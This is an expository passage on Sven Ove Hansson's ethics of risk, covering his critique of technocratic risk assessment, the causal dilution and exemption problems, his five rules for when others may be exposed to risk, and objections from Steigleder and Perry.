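Hansson continued to criticise technocratic assessment in *Fallacies of risk* (2004), where he identifies ten errors of reasoning common in public debates. He calls one of them the technocratic fallacy: it is a scientific question how dangerous something is, so scientists should decide whether it is acceptable. The conclusion doesn't follow, because knowing the size of a risk doesn't make anyone competent to decide whether other people should accept it. He cites Wendy Wagner's 1995 study of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which described a "science charade" in which authorities, industry and environmentalists sent scientists to argue about technical details when they really disagreed about policy.

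Two of the other fallacies concern expert advice. The consensus fallacy is to assume that a committee of experts must give a unanimous opinion. Committees often reach unanimity by watering down their conclusions, so politicians don't hear about the uncertainty that a minority opinion would have revealed. The infallibility fallacy is to infer that the public must be wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts. Experts have made mistakes before, and for someone who lives near a complex plant, the possibility that they are wrong again may be a large part of the risk.

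The climate scientist Judith Curry reproduced much of the essay on her blog, commenting that each fallacy has a converse and that both sides in the climate debate can use the list against each other (Curry 2013, *Fallacies of risk*). The converse of the technocratic fallacy would be to let politicians decide how dangerous something is because they decide whether to accept the risk. Hansson's 1987 division of labour already rules this out.

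In *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* (2010), Hansson criticised both sides more evenly. He rejected the views that risk is purely objective or purely subjective as failed attempts to simplify a complex concept. He argued that statements about risk contain both facts and values, and that the task is to identify each and understand how they combine. He had asked something similar of toxicologists in 1987.

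Hansson's most favourable judgement of risk analysis came in *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (2014), written with the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven. They conclude that risk analysis is a scientific field if it consists mainly of knowledge about risks and of concepts and methods for assessing, communicating and managing them. They use a model with five elements: the evidence, the knowledge base, a broad evaluation of the risk, a review by managers, and the decision. The model distinguishes the work of experts from that of decision-makers, and facts from values.

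Some founders of risk analysis claimed less for it than the title of Hansson's 1993 paper suggests. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) recalls that contributors to the first issue of its journal, *Risk Analysis*, did not regard risk assessment as a scientific method in the traditional sense, because it would always include questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer, such as how likely a very rare event is. The field therefore never fully agreed that risk analysis could give objective guidance, although energy debaters and some analysts, including Cohen, wrote as if the calculations could settle the matter.

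Hansson's tone had softened by 2014, but he was also asking a different question. In 1993 he asked whether risk analysis could give objective guidance on controversial issues, and in 2014 he asked whether it produces scientific knowledge. Epidemiologists produce scientific knowledge about vaccines, but that knowledge does not determine whether vaccination should be compulsory. Similarly, Hansson could consistently call risk analysis a science and deny that it can determine which risks a society should accept.

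## How did the criticism lead to a right not to be exposed to risk?

Anyone who denies that risk analysts can determine which risks are acceptable needs another way to decide when one person may expose another to risk. Hansson worked one out between 1993 and 2013. He starts from the claim that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and then asks when others may expose them despite that right.

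Hansson's early writings contain the parts of this idea but do not combine them. In 1987 he gave weight to individual risk and to voluntariness, but only as factors that people may reasonably weigh differently. He did not say that an exposed person has a claim against anyone. He wrote about rights in separate papers, *Individuals and Collective Actions* (1986) and *Rights and the Liberal Paradoxes* (1988). He published *What is Philosophy of Risk?* in 1996, and brought the two subjects together in a 2001 paper on rights and risks with Martin Peterson, a colleague at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He set out the full theory in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) and the book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

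In the 2004 paper, Hansson himself connects this theory with his criticism of risk analysis. He starts from the model he had criticised in 1993 and says he will show why it is insufficient and how to supplement it. He doesn't mention his 1982 and 1987 writings there, so any link with them is an inference, though a fairly safe one. In 1982 he had already objected to the idea that a large individual risk is acceptable if few people run it, and in 2001 he and Peterson wrote of a right against *involuntary* risks, which combined two of the factors from 1987 in one claim.

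### The repairman and the neighbours

The clearest case for such a claim is Hansson's example of a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person on hand can repair it. If the manager sends him in at once, he will finish the job but has a 90% probability of dying in an explosion immediately afterwards. The manager can instead let the gas out, which spares the repairman but gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% probability of dying from its toxic effects. The expected numbers of deaths are:

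- sending in the repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- letting out the gas: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Anyone who minimises expected deaths must send in the repairman, even though his risk is 900 times that of any neighbour. Hansson objects in the case of rare accidents that chance may not even out, but he can't make that objection here. If the neighbours' deaths are independent, the probability that fewer than two of them die is only about 1 in 2,000. Hansson grants that sending the man in is a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths, but argues that a rational manager may still refuse because it would be unfair to a single individual and infringe his rights.

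Sparing the repairman would lead to about nine more deaths on average, and many people would find that too many. Their answer may also depend on whether he is willing to go, which Hansson doesn't say. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson uses a milder case, where the choice is between a 0.9 probability of death for one person and a 0.01 probability for each of a hundred people, a difference of only 0.1 expected deaths. Someone could protect the individual in this case but not in the factory, so the examples support giving fairness some weight but don't settle how much.

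Hansson also describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the health risks. The people who live nearby bear all of the risks and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. The industry is acceptable under a standard analysis, which adds up everyone's benefits and risks, so that a large enough advantage to some people can always make up for a disadvantage to others.

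### The causal dilution problem

Moral philosophers have usually left cases with uncertain outcomes to decision theorists. The philosophers judge how good or bad each outcome is, and the decision theorists combine those values with the probabilities. Hansson thinks this method misses something morally relevant. Throwing a brick from a high building at a person differs morally from throwing one down without checking whether anyone is below, and he doubts that a calculation with probabilities can express the difference.

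He therefore asks how the main moral theories could be extended from actions with known outcomes to actions with uncertain ones, and calls this the causal dilution problem. Suppose we can use a theory to judge an act that is certain to lead to X and one that is certain to lead to Y. The problem is how to judge an act that may lead to either, with a given probability of each.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on everyone's wellbeing, have two obvious answers. One is to judge a risky act by what actually happens. Hansson imagines an engineer who does not reinforce a bridge before a single heavy transport, although the bridge has a 50% risk of collapse. The bridge holds, so on this view she acted rightly. Hansson finds that absurd, and useless to anyone who has to decide beforehand. In *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, Erman and Möller (2018) agree that ethics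 and the study of risk depend on each other, but they are less sure of this objection, because a utilitarian can hold that the right act is whatever turns out best and treat our uncertainty as one more practical circumstance. Hansson's objection assumes that a moral theory must guide action, and philosophers dispute this.

The other utilitarian answer is to maximise expected utility, which brings back the problem in the repairman example. In 2004 Hansson concluded that utilitarians had no plausible solution. He is more careful in the current version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2022. A utilitarian could adopt a different rule, such as choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, so the faults of maximising expected utility are not necessarily faults of utilitarianism.

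The American philosopher Robert Nozick had stated the problem for theories of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If a harm would violate someone's rights, how small a probability of that harm also violates them? If any probability does, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. If only probabilities above some limit do, somebody has to justify the limit. Nozick saw little hope of justifying one in a tradition which holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. That tradition sets no lower limit for harms that are certain to occur, so it is hard to see how it could set one for probabilities. Hansson accepts that a small probability of a great harm is not the same as a small harm, but he thinks that rights this strict leave no room for a principled limit on either. Duty-based theories have the same difficulty.

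Contract theorists ask what everyone could agree to. Requiring actual consent would give each resident a veto against every driver, and every driver a veto against anyone who heats a house with coal. Hypothetical consent requires an account of how people would choose in an imagined original situation, and the two best-known accounts disagree. John Rawls thought that people who knew nothing about their future place in society would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed that each of them had a known probability of ending up in each position, and concluded that they would maximise expected utility. Hansson points out that if people agree only because they all use the same rule for decisions under uncertainty, the result comes from that rule rather than from the contract.

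This survey of moral theories is not conclusive, because the theories' supporters may find answers that Hansson did not think of. He notes in *The Ethics of Risk* (*Difficulties for Moral Theories*) that few people had tried to apply such theories systematically to risk, so he had to investigate what they might be able to do. Erman and Möller report that many contract theorists now compare each person's likelihood of being harmed by an activity with the activity's benefits, while others want to judge the activity by the harm that actually occurs.

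### From the problem to the right

Hansson traces the failures to an assumption the theories share, that we can judge a risky act by the probabilities and values of its outcomes alone. He thinks it also matters who exposes whom to the risk, with what intention and with whose consent. The quarrel over nuclear energy arose partly from this difference. Supporters emphasised how small the risks were, while opponents objected to the act of risking a catastrophe, even an improbable one.

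He therefore replaces the causal dilution problem with the exemption problem. He assumes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed, through the actions of others, to a risk of negative impact such as damage to health or property. A prima facie right holds unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it. The exemption problem is to determine when such considerations override this right, so that one person may expose another to risk.

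When a right not to be exposed to risk is overridden, those who impose the risk still have obligations to the people they expose. *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (Hansson and Peterson, 2001) distinguishes five main types. Those who impose the risk should compensate the people exposed, keep them informed, make improvements, try to learn more and show a proper attitude. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, might have to tell the neighbours what it emits, keep looking for safer methods and pay for any damage. Hansson and Peterson argue that taking such obligations seriously is essential to making it acceptable to expose other people to risk. *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies* (Peterson and Hansson, 2004) applies the same idea to disputes about where to build industrial plants.

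This goes further than the 1987 argument. Unlike a factor that is merely outweighed, a right still creates obligations when it is overridden, so the neighbours still have a claim after the authorities have approved the plant.

### Five rules

Hansson tries to solve the exemption problem by proposing a rule for when it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk, then revising it each time he finds a case it handles badly.

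1. *A greater benefit outweighs the risk.* This permits the Swedish industry to endanger its neighbours for the sake of everyone else.
2. *A greater benefit to the exposed person outweighs the risk.* This protects the neighbours but forbids far too much. A resident of Stockholm gains nothing from being endangered by strangers' cars, and the strangers gain nothing from hers. The rule would stop all car traffic and almost all technology.
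3. *Either rule 2 is satisfied, or the risk is part of a system in which several people are exposed to the same risk and the exposed person's benefits from the system outweigh it.* Residents may now drive because they give each other the same permission. But the rule covers only exchanges of like for like. Suppose that you live near a factory whose product A you don't use, and that you use product B from a factory far away. One of that factory's neighbours uses A but not B. The two of you exchange different risks and benefits, and rule 3 has no place for this.
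4. *The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* This permits the exchange between the factories. It also permits a society in which an upper class leads a protected life and a lower class does all the dangerous work, provided that the lower class is marginally better off than it would be outside society.
5. *The risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* The exposed person can now demand a fair share of the advantages, and not merely some advantage.

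Hansson calls the fifth rule a preliminary proposal that needs to be specified in several respects. He contrasts it with the rule he ascribes to risk analysis, under which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, measured as harm weighted by probability. Suppose a plant produces benefits ten times as large as the risks to its neighbours. Under the risk analysts' rule, it doesn't matter whether those benefits go to the neighbours or to shareholders in another country, whereas under the fifth rule the acceptability of the risk can depend on who receives them.

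The two rules also require different arguments. A risk analyst who wants to expose Ms Smith to a risk has to show that the risk is acceptable in itself, whereas Hansson wants reasons for accepting that *she* is exposed to it.

### Is exposure a wrong if nothing happens?

Klimsza (2021), in *Sven Ove Hansson*, a two-page review of *The Ethics of Risk*, recommends the book to theologians and raises no objection to a right not to be exposed to risk. The German philosopher Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also wants a theory of risk based on rights, but he begins by asking why exposing someone to a risk should infringe a right when most risks never lead to harm. Hansson largely passes over this question.

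The legal philosopher Stephen Perry had argued that a risk is not itself a harm. For example, a toxin might make 25% of exposed workers ill. If those who fall ill are the ones with a certain unknown characteristic, the exposure does nothing to the others, and speaking of a risk to each worker only expresses our ignorance of who has the characteristic. Perry still thought that imposing a risk could infringe a right, because people have an interest in the security of their other interests.

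Steigleder starts from what a reasonable person can know. Smith aims a pistol at Jones and pulls the trigger without knowing whether the pistol is loaded. It turns out to be empty, so Jones was never in danger. Smith still should not have done it, because he had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. Similarly, nobody can rule out that a given worker has the characteristic that makes the toxin dangerous. Steigleder concludes that a right not to be harmed includes a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm without sufficient reason.

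Steigleder gives Hansson's right a firmer basis than Hansson does. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson recommends the right mainly because it accounts for important moral intuitions. Steigleder's version also includes an exception from the start, since it is a right only against risks imposed without sufficient reason.

### Does the right forbid too much?

Hansson responds to the charge that a right not to be exposed to risk would make society impossible by saying that other considerations often override the right. Steigleder doubts that the exchange of risks can justify enough exceptions. Even if drivers may endanger each other because they all drive, this doesn't permit them to endanger pedestrians and cyclists who have no car. Hansson also lets people exchange different risks, which could include pedestrians and cyclists, but Steigleder finds it difficult to assess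 whether such an exchange is fair.

The pedestrian can gain from the wider exchange of risks and benefits, since she may depend on ambulances and delivery vans. But to check that the system works to her advantage, someone would have to assess most of the risks and benefits she faces from living in a modern society, and then do the same for everyone else. Hansson gives no method for this.

Steigleder prefers to add a second principle, a right to impose some risks on others. He thinks a general ban on minor risks would restrict people's freedom out of proportion to the harm it prevented. Someone with a bad cold need not isolate herself from everyone, though she should keep her distance and avoid especially vulnerable people. People may also take risks of serious harm to individuals if they can control those risks, as a careful driver does. All other risks need a special justification, such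 as the informed and voluntary consent of the people exposed.

This explains more simply why the pedestrian can't forbid driving, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Careful drivers sometimes kill people, and Steigleder admits that the example is controversial. Careful driving also doesn't prevent exhaust fumes, which Hansson counts among the risks of traffic. Steigleder and Hansson also disagree less than it first seems, because Hansson and Peterson had already set the individual's right against the rights of industries to carry out risky activities.

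### Who decides, and does weighing return?

The fifth rule depends heavily on the word "equitable", but in his 2004 paper Hansson neither defines it nor says who should apply it. It could mean that everyone bears the same risk, or that everyone gains equally once risks and benefits are both counted. Hansson has since added one specification in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he suggests that the system can be required to eliminate, or compensate for, social inequalities caused by disease and disability.

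Hansson's 1987 argument implies that citizens should settle the remaining questions, including what counts as equitable, through democratic politics, because the answers depend on values. But people usually appeal to a right when they want protection from a majority. If the majority decides what is equitable, a few families living beside a planned waste store may get little from their right except the obligations others still owe them when it is overridden.

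It is also unclear by whose standards a system works to a person's advantage. A research project at Stockholm University proposes that the strength of a person's right against risk should depend on how much she values what it protects, and treats her attitude to risk as evidence of how much she values it. The same emission could then infringe a cautious neighbour's right more seriously than a bold one's. Regulators would find this hard to apply to 10,000 neighbours, but if they ignore it, they have to decide for those neighbours what their safety is worth.

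To know whether Ms Smith gains from the system, we have to weigh her risks against her benefits. Hansson concedes in a note that adding up a single person's benefits and harms is also somewhat problematic, but he doesn't discuss this further. To know whether her share is fair, we also have to compare her with other people. Van de Poel (2025) treats it as an open moral question whether governments should aim for the greatest good or take individual rights into account, and how they should weigh those rights if they do.

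The reintroduced weighing is still more restricted than the kind Hansson rejected. Under the fifth rule, no gain to shareholders, however large, can by itself justify a risk to Ms Smith. This restriction works best for lasting arrangements such as traffic or industry, in which people can receive something in return for the risks they bear.

It is less useful for the gas leak. The repairman has a right not to be exposed to risk, but so does each of the 10,000 neighbours, and the manager has to expose somebody. If the repairman knew about such emergencies when he took the job, and receives good pay and protection for it, his exposure may be part of an equitable system. If he is an ordinary mechanic who happened to be on duty, it probably isn't. Hansson does not return to the case after stating his rules. A manager who consulted them would still have to decide whether sparing one man from a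 90% risk is worth ten expected deaths among the neighbours.
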